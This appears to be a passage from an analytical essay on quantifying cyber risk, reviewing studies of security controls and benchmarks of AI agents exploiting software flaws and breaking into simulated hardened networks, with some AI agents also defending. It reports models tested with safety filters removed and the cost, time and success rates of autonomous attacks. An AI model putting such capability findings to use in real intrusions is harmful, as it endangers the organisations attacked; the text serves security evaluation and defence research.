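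Woods and Böhme propose a causal model that treats security, threat and exposure as separate factors. Researchers can't observe these directly, so they infer them from indicators. When studies account for threat and exposure, security helps to explain differences in rates of compromise, especially if the studies use several indicators of security. *Cyber Risk Structure*, an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, similarly links differences in damage to attack pressure, exposure and how effectively organisations limit harmful activity.

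In a study of web-hosting companies that Woods and Seymour review, a company's exposure, measured by the number of internet addresses and domains it managed, explained 71% of the variance in abuse of its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A company with ten times as many domains would probably have far more abused ones even if it protected each of them equally well, so this result doesn't show that security hardly matters.

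### A survey of Israeli firms

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of defences from the reasons firms adopt them. They analysed responses to a compulsory official survey from 2020–21 by 993 firms that knew about the Israeli government's 2017 guidance on cyber defence. Each firm reported which of 20 security measures it used and whether it had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months.

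In an ordinary regression, each extra security measure was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident, even after controlling for size, industry and internet use. This is the misleading result that Woods and Böhme warn about.

Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, something that affects the number of measures but has no other connection with incidents. Their instrument was whether the firm had fully implemented the guidance. In the unadjusted data, firms that had done so used an average of 15.8 measures, and 42% of them had an incident. The other firms averaged 14.7 measures, and 49% had an incident. If the extra 1.1 measures caused the whole 7-point difference, each measure would lower the chance of an incident by about 6.4 percentage points. With adjustments for the type of firm, the estimate was 4.7 points.

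For a large firm with high revenue, online sales and cloud services, going from 13 security measures to 18 would reduce the chance of an incident from 81% to 58%. Adopting six basic measures, such as two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, would reduce it from 80% to 42%. These estimates are very uncertain. For the five extra measures, the 95% confidence interval implied by the standard error runs from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of 4.

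The method also assumes that the guidance affects incidents only through the measures firms adopt, which is doubtful. Among firms with all six basic measures, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance had an incident, compared with 65% of the others. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, since firms in the second group may have added their measures after an attack. But firms that follow guidance carefully may also set up the same measures better, and part of the estimated benefit of having more measures would then come from good management. Gandal and colleagues also note that some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which would make the measures look less effective than they are.

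The survey also only partly tests a success curve. Its "incidents" include failed attempts that the firm's security team had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The main regression assumes that every extra measure has the same effect, so it can't test Gordon and Loeb's assumption that returns diminish.

### Which controls help most

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies that compared security controls with what later happened to real organisations. Seven came from academia and 11 from industry, including several from insurers, who know which of their customers made claims. The most effective step was consistently to reduce the "attack surface", meaning the parts of a system that outsiders can reach. Prompt patching came second. The patching result supports the general idea behind Lippmann and Riordan's model of patching delays, but not its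 exact numbers.

The insurance broker Marsh compared customers' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Woods and Seymour give these results, in which a higher number means a greater reduction in claims:

| Control | Reduction measure |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down unnecessary features) | 5.58 |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 |
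| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Marsh tested each control separately, so the numbers may reflect other differences between customers. A firm that hardens its systems probably does many other things well, and multiplying the figures would count some of the same benefits more than once.

Another insurer, At-Bay, found that 0.19% of customers running Microsoft's Exchange email software made a claim, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. Coalition, also an insurer, found that organisations using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. The industry studies had no conventional peer review and often left out details of their methods.

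The results for multi-factor authentication are harder to reconcile. A Microsoft study found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of account compromise by 99%, yet it came last in Marsh's comparison. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's customers face more capable attackers. A Google study gives some support to the second explanation. Authentication through a device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks, so targeted attacks were about four times as likely to get through.

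A control can also be associated with a better outcome that it didn't cause. Organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for organisations without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a firm restore its files, so the likely explanation is that firms that use it are also better prepared in other ways.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, which is a further problem for any scale of defence that counts controls. Asking experts to rank the controls doesn't solve it. In *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, by Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), most of the 30 security professionals surveyed rated every one of 20 standard controls effective. When they chose up to three as the most effective, no control got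 more than seven votes.

### Verendel's criticism

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed work on measuring security published between 1981 and 2008 and argued that the validity of most methods was still "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics, computer science and reliability engineering, but had seldom compared the results with data from systems in use. Many of their assumptions had little empirical support, and Verendel warned that relying on untested methods was itself risky.

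The security specialist Adam Shostack replied in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* that the hypothesis under attack was too broad. He argued that it may be impossible to represent "health" correctly with numbers, but doctors can still measure many useful aspects of it. The same could be true of security. One commenter on Shostack's post quoted Verendel as saying that the paper was "clearly not attempting to reject modeling or quantification". Another predicted that a similar survey in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion, unless researchers began designing experiments that could disprove their hypotheses.

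That prediction was roughly right. *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification Methods* (Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes, 2015) examined the same problem six years after Verendel. In 2021 Woods and Böhme asked which security interventions effectively reduce harm and concluded that the answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". Some estimates of a control's value still come from risk models. For example, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cyber Security Cost Effectiveness for Business Risk Reduction* (2022) modelled the effect of improving four controls.

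The later field studies answer part of Verendel's criticism. Holm tested a widely used assumption and found it flawed, and Gandal and colleagues addressed the problem of timing. Woods and Seymour could rank some controls because they included industry data and looked for results that several studies had reproduced. But few of the studies they reviewed were designed to show cause and effect, and none was a randomised trial.

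### What repeated attacks by AI agents could add

The evidence best supports the models' qualitative claims that leaving more flaws open and patching slowly both increase risk. There is no comparable evidence for the specific durations in the McQueen model, for either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions, or for the rule that attackers continue only while they expect a profit. Testing that rule would require knowing what attackers spent and when they gave up, which records of detected intrusions rarely show.

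Controlled tests with AI agents could supply much of this missing information. Testers can restore a network to the same starting state and attack it hundreds of times, recording the time and cost of every attempt, including failures. They can also assign each attempt to a defence level at random. This removes the confounding in comparisons between firms, where well-defended firms may attract more attacks or may have added their controls only after a breach.

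Such a test could check the exponential assumption directly. Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts and half succeed within five hours. If its success rate is constant, about 50 of the remaining 100 attempts should succeed in the next five hours. A result of 30 would be four standard errors too low and strong evidence that the rate falls, either because the agent runs out of new approaches to try or because some attempts start badly and never recover.

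Two hundred attempts by one agent still represent only one kind of attacker, because they all rely on the same training and probably share many blind spots. Laboratory tests also can't show how often real attackers will target a particular firm or how well its staff will maintain a control after installing it, so estimating the firm's yearly risk would still require field data on both.

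## AI agents against software protections and hardened networks

Testers could measure a success curve directly by having an agent attack the same target at several defence levels. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) comes close, but it has only two levels. Its headline scores (157 successes in 898 cases for Claude Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5) come from targets with standard protections switched off. The agents also tried again with the protections on. AISI has tested agents on whole networks, first a weakly defended one and later one with much stronger controls. In all these tests the defences were in place beforehand, and no defender reacted to the attack.

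### The same flaws with protections off and on

Of the flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the part of Chrome and similar browsers that runs JavaScript) and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has one attempt of up to two hours to run code with privileges it should not have and retrieve a hidden flag. Another AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and rejects any exploit that relied on a different flaw.

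Testers can switch two protections on or off for each kind of software. For every kind, one of the two randomises where things are stored in memory so that an attacker can't predict their location. The second protection varies. In ordinary programs it detects a common type of memory corruption, in the browser it limits what a corrupted object can reach, and in the kernel it restricts access to some parts.

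Wang and colleagues first did a full run with the protections off, then turned them on and repeated every task that an agent had solved. The last column below gives the share of each model's solved tasks that it solved again with the protections on.

| Model | Protections off | Protections on | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
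| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

In one case, GPT-5.4 started from a flaw that crashed only a debugging version of a browser, and turned it into an exploit that worked on the normal version with protections turned off. When Wang and colleagues turned the protections back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run its own code.

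The paper counts 69 exploits that still worked with the protections on: 37 in ordinary programs, 20 in the browser and 12 in the kernel. These totals combine all the models' results, so a flaw that two models exploited counts twice. Together, the models exploited between 50 and 69 different flaws with the protections on.

All of these results come from models with their deployment filters removed. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. Models can still refuse tasks without the filters because of their training, and GPT-5.4 declined 36. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early because they judged a flaw impossible to exploit. A low score can therefore reflect refusal or giving up early as well as a lack of skill.

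### How the protections changed the ranking

Mythos Preview had 31% more successes than GPT-5.5 with the protections off, and more than twice as many as GPT-5.5 with them on. Its lead still shrank from 37 flaws to 24, because both models succeeded much less often with the protections on. A chart of raw success rates would therefore show the two curves getting closer together, even though the ratio between them grew.

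GPT-5.4 had about a third as many successes as Mythos Preview, the leading model, against unprotected software, but only a fifteenth as many against protected software. Someone who knew only the unprotected scores would greatly overestimate how useful GPT-5.4 would be against software with these protections, relative to Mythos Preview.

The order of the two leaders also depends on the kind of software.

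| Software | Mythos Preview: off | On | Surviving share | GPT-5.5: off | On | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 23% | 71 | 10 | 14% |
| Browser | 38 | 17 | 45% | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 25% | 22 | 8 | 36% |

GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, both with and without the protections. The ranking reversed between kinds of software, but adding protections didn't reverse it for any of the three. The kernel counts are small, so luck could account for part of GPT-5.5's lead.

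The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of targets. Kernel flaws make up 21% of the benchmark. If each model kept its success rate on each kind of software, GPT-5.5 would lead once that share passed about 56% with the protections off, or about 61% with them on. A government worried about attacks on Linux servers and a company that makes browsers could reasonably rank the two models differently.

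The test conditions also differed slightly between the leaders. Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Two AI judges checked GPT-5.5's exploits, and people settled disagreements, but only one judge checked Mythos Preview's. In a comparison with human reviewers, that judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that relied on an unrelated flaw. At this error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have been wrongly accepted, too few to change the ranking.

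Mythos Preview also has two versions. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and that the April version was much stronger. Wang and colleagues don't specify which one they tested.

The definition of success matters more. Many agents retrieved the flag by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were given, and Wang and colleagues didn't count these as successes. If they had, Mythos Preview would have scored 226 and GPT-5.5 210 with the protections off, a lead of only 8%. The stricter rule suits a test of whether a particular flaw is dangerous. But an attacker can use any flaw that works, so the looser count is closer to the probability of a break-in, which is what a success curve should show.

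### How much of the fall comes from the protections

Wang and colleagues repeated only the tasks that an agent had already solved. This saves a lot of computing, but it exaggerates the effect of the protections, because some of the first successes were probably lucky.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of exploiting each of 200 flaws, with or without protections. It exploits about 100 in a first run without protections. If testers turn the protections on and repeat only those 100, it exploits about 50, and the protections seem to have halved its success. Repeating all 200 would give about 100 again.

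More generally, let *p* be the chance of exploiting a given flaw with the protections off and *q* the chance with them on. The expected number of successes in a full second run is the sum of *q* over all the flaws. If the second run covers only the flaws exploited in the first, the expected number is the sum of *p* × *q*, which can't be larger and is usually smaller. The 45 and 21 in the table are therefore probably lower than full second runs would have produced.

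Testers could correct for this by also rerunning the successful attempts with the protections still off. If the protections reduce an agent's chances on every flaw by the same factor, that factor is *s*/*r*, where *r* is the share of its successes the agent repeats without protections and *s* is the share it repeats with them. Wang and colleagues report no such control run, so *r* is unknown. If Mythos Preview could repeat 70% of its successes without protections, the protections would have cut its success rate to 41% of the original level, not 29%. If GPT-5.5 could repeat only 43% of its own, the protections would have affected both models equally.

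Luck alone is very unlikely to explain the whole fall. It could explain Mythos Preview's fall only if the model would repeat fewer than three in ten of its successes under the same conditions. Opus 4.6 lost all 15 of its successes, which would have a probability of about 1 in 33,000 if it had an independent 50% chance of repeating each one. The protections clearly work, but their exact effect on each model is uncertain.

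The two-hour limit may also make the protections look stronger than they are. Mythos Preview's successful attempts on unprotected targets took 55 minutes on average. If a protection tripled the time needed for a 55-minute exploit, the attempt would run out of time and count as a failure, even though an attacker with more time would succeed. Testers would need to repeat the protected tasks with a longer limit to tell whether the protections prevent exploits or only delay them.

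It is also unclear how many of the flaws can be exploited at all, because the benchmark doesn't include a known working exploit for every task. Across all runs with the protections off, including some longer ones, the models exploited 239 different flaws, or 27% of the total. GPT-6 Astra's later score of 42.4%, reported by noze, would correspond to about 381 flaws in whatever setting OpenAI used. The maximum with the protections on could be much lower, since the kernel restriction may make some flaws impossible to exploit. If an agent's success rate falls to 5% as protections are added, it could be failing on most of the flaws that are still exploitable or exploiting nearly all of them.

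#### The cost of each success

Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task with the protections off. Running it on the whole benchmark therefore cost about $31,000, or $259 per success. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 cost less per task ($25.43 and $21.76) but more per success ($423 and about $1,300).

If a full run with the protections on cost the same as one without them and produced only the successes in the table, GPT-5.5 would cost roughly $1,480 per success and GPT-5.4 roughly $7,600. GPT-5.4 would then cost about five times as much per success as GPT-5.5, compared with 1.6 times as much against unprotected targets. Both dollar figures are probably too high, because a full run would probably find a few more exploits.

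#### Points between off and on

ExploitGym's design would allow a more detailed curve. It has two protections for each kind of software, so agents could be tested with neither, either one alone, or both. The published comparison doesn't show how much each protection contributed. One might stop most exploits while the other adds almost nothing, or the two might be effective only in combination. Testing each protection alone would settle this, and would probably help developers more than another model's scores with neither and both.

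### A weakly defended network and the effect of more tokens

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can write an exploit for a flaw it is given, while AISI's ranges test whether an agent can find its own way through a network. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, has four sections and a protected database as the final target. The agent starts with access to the network but no login credentials. AISI built in a route to the target.

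Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version that AISI tested later succeeded in six of ten. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten, while The Decoder gives an earlier result of two. A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be due to chance.

These results depend on a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that the models completed more steps on average as they used more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its three successes in ten don't show the most it could do. AISI also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets.

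For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, AISI's chart averages over 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so a bend in one of these curves at 10 million tokens could come from the change in the sample. For Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the chart averages over ten attempts up to 100 million tokens.

The average number of steps completed can also rise with the budget while the probability of a complete attack stays at zero. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps with the full budget and never completed the attack. To produce a success curve, testers would need to plot the share of attempts that reached the final target within each budget.

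ExploitGym makes a similar comparison using time instead of tokens. Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 up to six hours to exploit each unprotected flaw. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within 30 minutes and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well after two hours, without clearly levelling off. A short time limit would therefore understate the gap between the two models.

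Even on a single task, a higher token limit can turn an unreliable result into a reliable one. AISI's set of narrower cyber tasks includes six that it estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The task was the same, so the success rate reflected the limit as much as the model, and the two should be reported together.

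### Zero Energy, a network with stronger controls

AISI published results from a harder range, called Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

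The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its controls include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The agent was told only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, and AISI didn't plant a route to them.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

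| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

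Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because an agent could succeed in them just by finding the planted route and applying known methods.

#### One defence level, several budgets

The two Astra models have the same success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of the time and cost about 60% less. Their success rates would have differed if AISI had set a shorter time limit. None of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs had succeeded after five hours, but six (50%) had after 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra could have completed at most five of its 11 runs (45%) by then. These figures measure how success changes with time against the same defence.

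The fastest of the 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes. If break-in times followed an exponential distribution with a median of 15.4 hours, there would be only about a 6% chance that every run took at least that long. This is weak evidence that the agent needs a minimum amount of time to explore the network before it has much chance of success, similar to the learning phase that Jonsson and Olovsson described in their student attackers.

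Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At least half of its runs therefore used fewer than the 100 million tokens AISI allowed on The Last Ones. The median run cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens.

These sums are tiny compared with the likely value of a company's confidential research, so computing costs alone would hardly deter anyone with access to such a model without its safeguards.

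AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra would also have scored zero with a five-hour limit, so Sol's failure shows only that it couldn't break in with the budget and instructions it had.

Sol's failure would have been hard to predict from easier tests. On Irregular's tests of individual network-attack skills, Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. But small differences compound over a long attack. An agent with a 94% chance of passing each stage would complete 30 independent stages only about 16% of the time. Zero Energy probably also required abilities that the shorter tests didn't measure, such as doing original research on an unfamiliar system.

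#### What made the attack easier or harder

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as it usually does. The other caveats are about the network, which in some ways made the test easier than AISI intended.

The most important is a configuration mistake that let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they in effect started with a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence about moving through a hardened network but little evidence about breaking in from outside. The mistake doesn't obviously explain the difference between the models, since Sol presumably benefited from it too.

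AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Most importantly for a real company, no security team was watching, so an agent could act conspicuously and still continue, provided the automated protection didn't stop it.

Other features could have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up documentation or download tools. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. A larger network gives an attacker more to search but also more possible ways in.

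AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities, since better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. That is reasonable for this range, but the models might succeed less often against a real company, which might have the protections the range lacks, current updates and a security team.

### Why two networks don't make a curve

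AISI's published results don't show how any single model's success changes between The Last Ones, taken as a low defence level, and Zero Energy, taken as a high one. Its April and May results for The Last Ones and its December results for Zero Energy have no model in common. Plotting the best result from each would show success rising from 60% against the weak network to 100% against the strong one, which would wrongly suggest that better defences help the attacker. The rise comes from comparing Mythos Preview with newer models.

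Testing the Astra models on The Last Ones would solve this problem, but that range and Zero Energy also differ in their layout, software and goal, and in whether AISI planted a route. A network without a planted route could be much harder to attack even with the same controls, because the agent would have no guarantee that a way through existed. If a model did worse on Zero Energy, the stronger controls might account for only part of the drop.

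AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment and, like The Last Ones, has no active defenders. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it because the model got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, compared with six of ten on The Last Ones. The design of the range alone may therefore halve a model's success rate, though ten attempts on each range are too few to be sure.

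AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but, according to Thesis9, can't say precisely how much harder. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, which is one measure of defender effort. But much of that time went into creating a fictional company, which a real defender wouldn't need to do. Thesis9 also points out that the five months AISI spent building the test aren't comparable to the five hours the model took to pass it.

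Without a scale, it was hard to predict how long the range would remain useful. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for a lot longer. For the budgets AISI allowed, Sol's 50% defence level is probably below Zero Energy and those of the two Astra models are probably above it, but the results don't show how far above. Twelve successes in a row also leave some uncertainty about the true success rate. GPT-6 Astra's failure against Irregular's fully hardened targets suggests only that the model has a limit somewhere.

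AISI could test several levels of defence by building copies of the Zero Energy network with fewer controls and running the same models on each, with the same layout, goal and budget. A model's success rate on the weakest copy would show whether it could carry out the attack at all. Sol would be especially informative because its success rate, now zero, must rise at some point if removing controls makes the network easy enough. For the Astra models, AISI would have to add controls instead, starting with the Windows protections it turned off.

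In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test agents separately from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside. If everything else stays the same, the difference between the two success rates will show how much protection the outer defences provide.

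## AI agents against defenders who respond

In the tests on software protections and hardened networks, nobody changed the defences once the attack began. These tests included Zero Energy, which had no security team. An active defender can repair a flaw, change a password or disconnect a machine while the attacker is still working, so the defence level *d* may rise or fall within a single run. A defender who notices the intrusion may also end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

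A simple race shows what this does to a success curve. Suppose the attacker needs *T* hours on average to reach the goal, the defender needs *R* hours on average to find and remove the attacker, and both times follow exponential distributions. The attacker finishes first with probability

*R* / (*R* + *T*)

| Defender's average response time | No defender | 40 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
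| Fast agent (*T* = 10 hours) | 100% | 80% | 50% | 9% |
| Slow agent (*T* = 40 hours) | 100% | 50% | 20% | 2% |

With enough time and no defender, both agents always succeed, so their success rates are the same. The rates differ against a defender who responds in 10 hours. Each agent's 50% defence level, measured as the defender's response time, equals the agent's average break-in time.

Extra time also helps the attacker less when a defender responds. With no defender, the fast agent has a 91% chance of success within a day and almost 100% within a week. Against the 10-hour defender, it has about a 50% chance within a day, and the rest of the week adds almost nothing.

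In real contests, the defender may only slow the attacker down, or may open a new way in by mistake. Researchers have begun to study this by putting AI agents on both sides.

### Two simulated networks with AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. The agent had an hour to collect flags from as many machines as it could. They first ran the attack with no defender, then tried three ways of deploying AI defenders:

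- one agent on a single machine that seemed likely to lie on the attacker's route
- a separate agent on every machine, with no coordination between them
- one central agent with administrator access to every machine

They tried each arrangement with Opus 4.6 as the defender and again with alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. Each pair of figures below gives the one for Opus 4.6 first.

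| Network and defence | Flags protected | First flag taken after | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 machines:** no defender | 0% | 29 min | – |
| Agent on one web server | 33% / 33% | 53 / 38 min | $10.39 / $7.88 |
| Agent on every machine | 100% / 100% | Never | $11 / $51 |
| One central agent | 100% / 100% | Never | $2.81 / $6.41 |
| **30 machines:** no defender | 33% | 22 min | – |
| Agent on one web server | 40% / 40% | 34 / 47 min | $2.10 / $11 |
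| Agent on one database | 33% / 33% | 26 / 51 min | $2.30 / $15 |
| Agent on one employee's computer | 30% / 33% | 23 / 32 min | $1.85 / $2.65 |
| Agent on every machine | 100% / 100% | Never | $63 / $2.15 |
| One central agent | 100% / 100% | Never | $1.31 / $2.05 |

On the larger network, the attacker missed 10 of the 30 flags even with no defender, so a figure of 33% there means the defence protected no additional flags. Defending one web server saved two more flags, but when Opus 4.6 defended the employee's computer, the attacker took one more flag than with no defender.

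The times to the first flag are probably unreliable, since the table gives only one result for each condition. With alias2-mini defending a database, the attacker took 51 minutes to capture the first flag, more than twice as long as with no defender. But the attacker never reached the part of the network that held the databases, so the defender is very unlikely to have caused the delay.

#### Does success fall as spending rises?

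These are the nearest published figures to a curve of attack success against defender spending. For the larger network and Opus 4.6, in order of cost, they are:

| Defender's spending | $0 | $1.31 | $1.85 | $2.10 | $2.30 | $63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags taken, out of 30 | 20 | 0 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 0 |

The attacker's success didn't fall steadily as defences got more expensive. The cheapest defence stopped the attack completely, while three more expensive ones did almost nothing. With alias2-mini, the two cheapest defences ($2.05 and $2.15) protected every flag, and the three most expensive protected at most two extra flags.

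The dollar figures cover only the bill for running the defender's model. The central agent was cheap to run because it already had administrator access to every machine, and the figures leave out the cost of that access. The bills are also hard to explain. Thirty alias2-mini agents cost about 7 cents each on the larger network, while six cost $8.50 each on the smaller one.

The number of machines defended is a more sensible way to order the levels of defence. On the smaller network, the attacker captured six flags with no machines defended, four with one defended and none with all six defended. On the larger network, it captured 20 flags with no machines defended, 18 to 21 with one defended and none with 30 defended. Tests on the larger network with five, ten or twenty defended machines would show whether protection grows gradually or appears only when almost every route is closed.

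#### How the defenders won

On the larger network, the successful defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues didn't measure whether ordinary users could still do their work. Disconnecting the servers would give the same protection, so a defence that scores 100% may be unacceptable in practice.

The defenders also did most of their work before they had much to respond to. Alias2-mini finished its first round of hardening in 3–5 minutes and Opus 4.6 in 4–15, while with no defender, the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to take a flag. The result shows that a quick defender can harden a weak network before an attacker gets far, but it gives little information about finding and removing an attacker who is already inside.

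### Longer exercises on larger networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that provides simulated networks for military and government training. The defenders had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and every administrator password. In these exercises, success meant complete control of a machine.

| Exercise | Defender | Length of run | Machines taken |
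|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military scenario | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| | None, all sessions | About 48 h | All 15, plus one more |
| | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | None |
| | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | None |

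On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed every user's password but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and found the new passwords in its records. The defender nearly tripled the length of the attack but still lost control of the network.

Alias2-mini detected the same attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But Alias2-mini then changed no passwords, and it accidentally locked itself out four hours into the exercise. It was the worse defender of the two, so ranking them by time to detect would have given the wrong order.

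The paper reports that defence cut attackers' success to 0–55% of the undefended level. That range covers only the best defence in each scenario, and the comparisons behind it are loose. The 55% compares the six machines the attacker took over against a defender with the 11 it took over in the more successful of two undefended sessions. In the other undefended session, some workstations crashed, and the attacker also took over six machines.

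In the military scenario, the attacker had about 48 hours when there was no defender and less than seven when there was one. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker took three machines in about four hours. Against Alias2-mini, the attacker took none in a similar time, but Alias2-mini had put its traffic rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure to the network's existing protections. The undefended session had the same protections, so the difference between three machines and none may be chance.

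Several of the researchers work for companies with an interest in the results. Alias Robotics develops CAI, the software that ran the agents, and alias2-mini is apparently its model. CYBER RANGES supplied the larger exercises and employs some of the co-authors. The paper nevertheless declares no competing interests, and it concludes that small models run on an organisation's own computers can be competent defenders. Its tables include alias2-mini's failures, but researchers with no commercial interest in the results should repeat the work.

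### When the service has to stay up

An earlier study by some of the same researchers did measure availability. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 attack-and-defence contests of 15 minutes each. The two teams in each contest received identical vulnerable machines. Each team used separate attack and defence agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The platform regularly checked whether each machine's services still worked.

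| Result | Teams (of 46) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept full service | 11 | 23.9% |
| Repaired a flaw, kept full service and had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders repaired flaws significantly more often than attackers broke in. This advantage disappeared when they also had to keep the service running, because they often changed unrelated settings, such as those for remote login. According to the contest records, 14 of the 25 teams that made a repair lost some availability, compared with 7 of the 21 that made none.

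The original comparison also favoured defence, since repairing one flaw on a machine you control is a different task from breaking into somebody else's. The contest records show no sign that the repairs kept attackers out. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had repaired something (32%) and 5 of the 21 others (24%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some attackers may have got in before the repair or used another flaw, and a flaw that is easy to find helps both sides.

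The contests also don't show that attack and defence are equally hard. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates between breaking in and repairing while maintaining full service runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, put a price on disruption. They ran 134 two-hour episodes on a network of 37 virtual machines, with an automated attack program and, in some episodes, simulated employees doing ordinary work. Defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. Each action cost points according to how much the organisation needed the machine, and so did each machine the attacker controlled.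 These are the average costs against the more wide-ranging of two attack strategies, with employees present:

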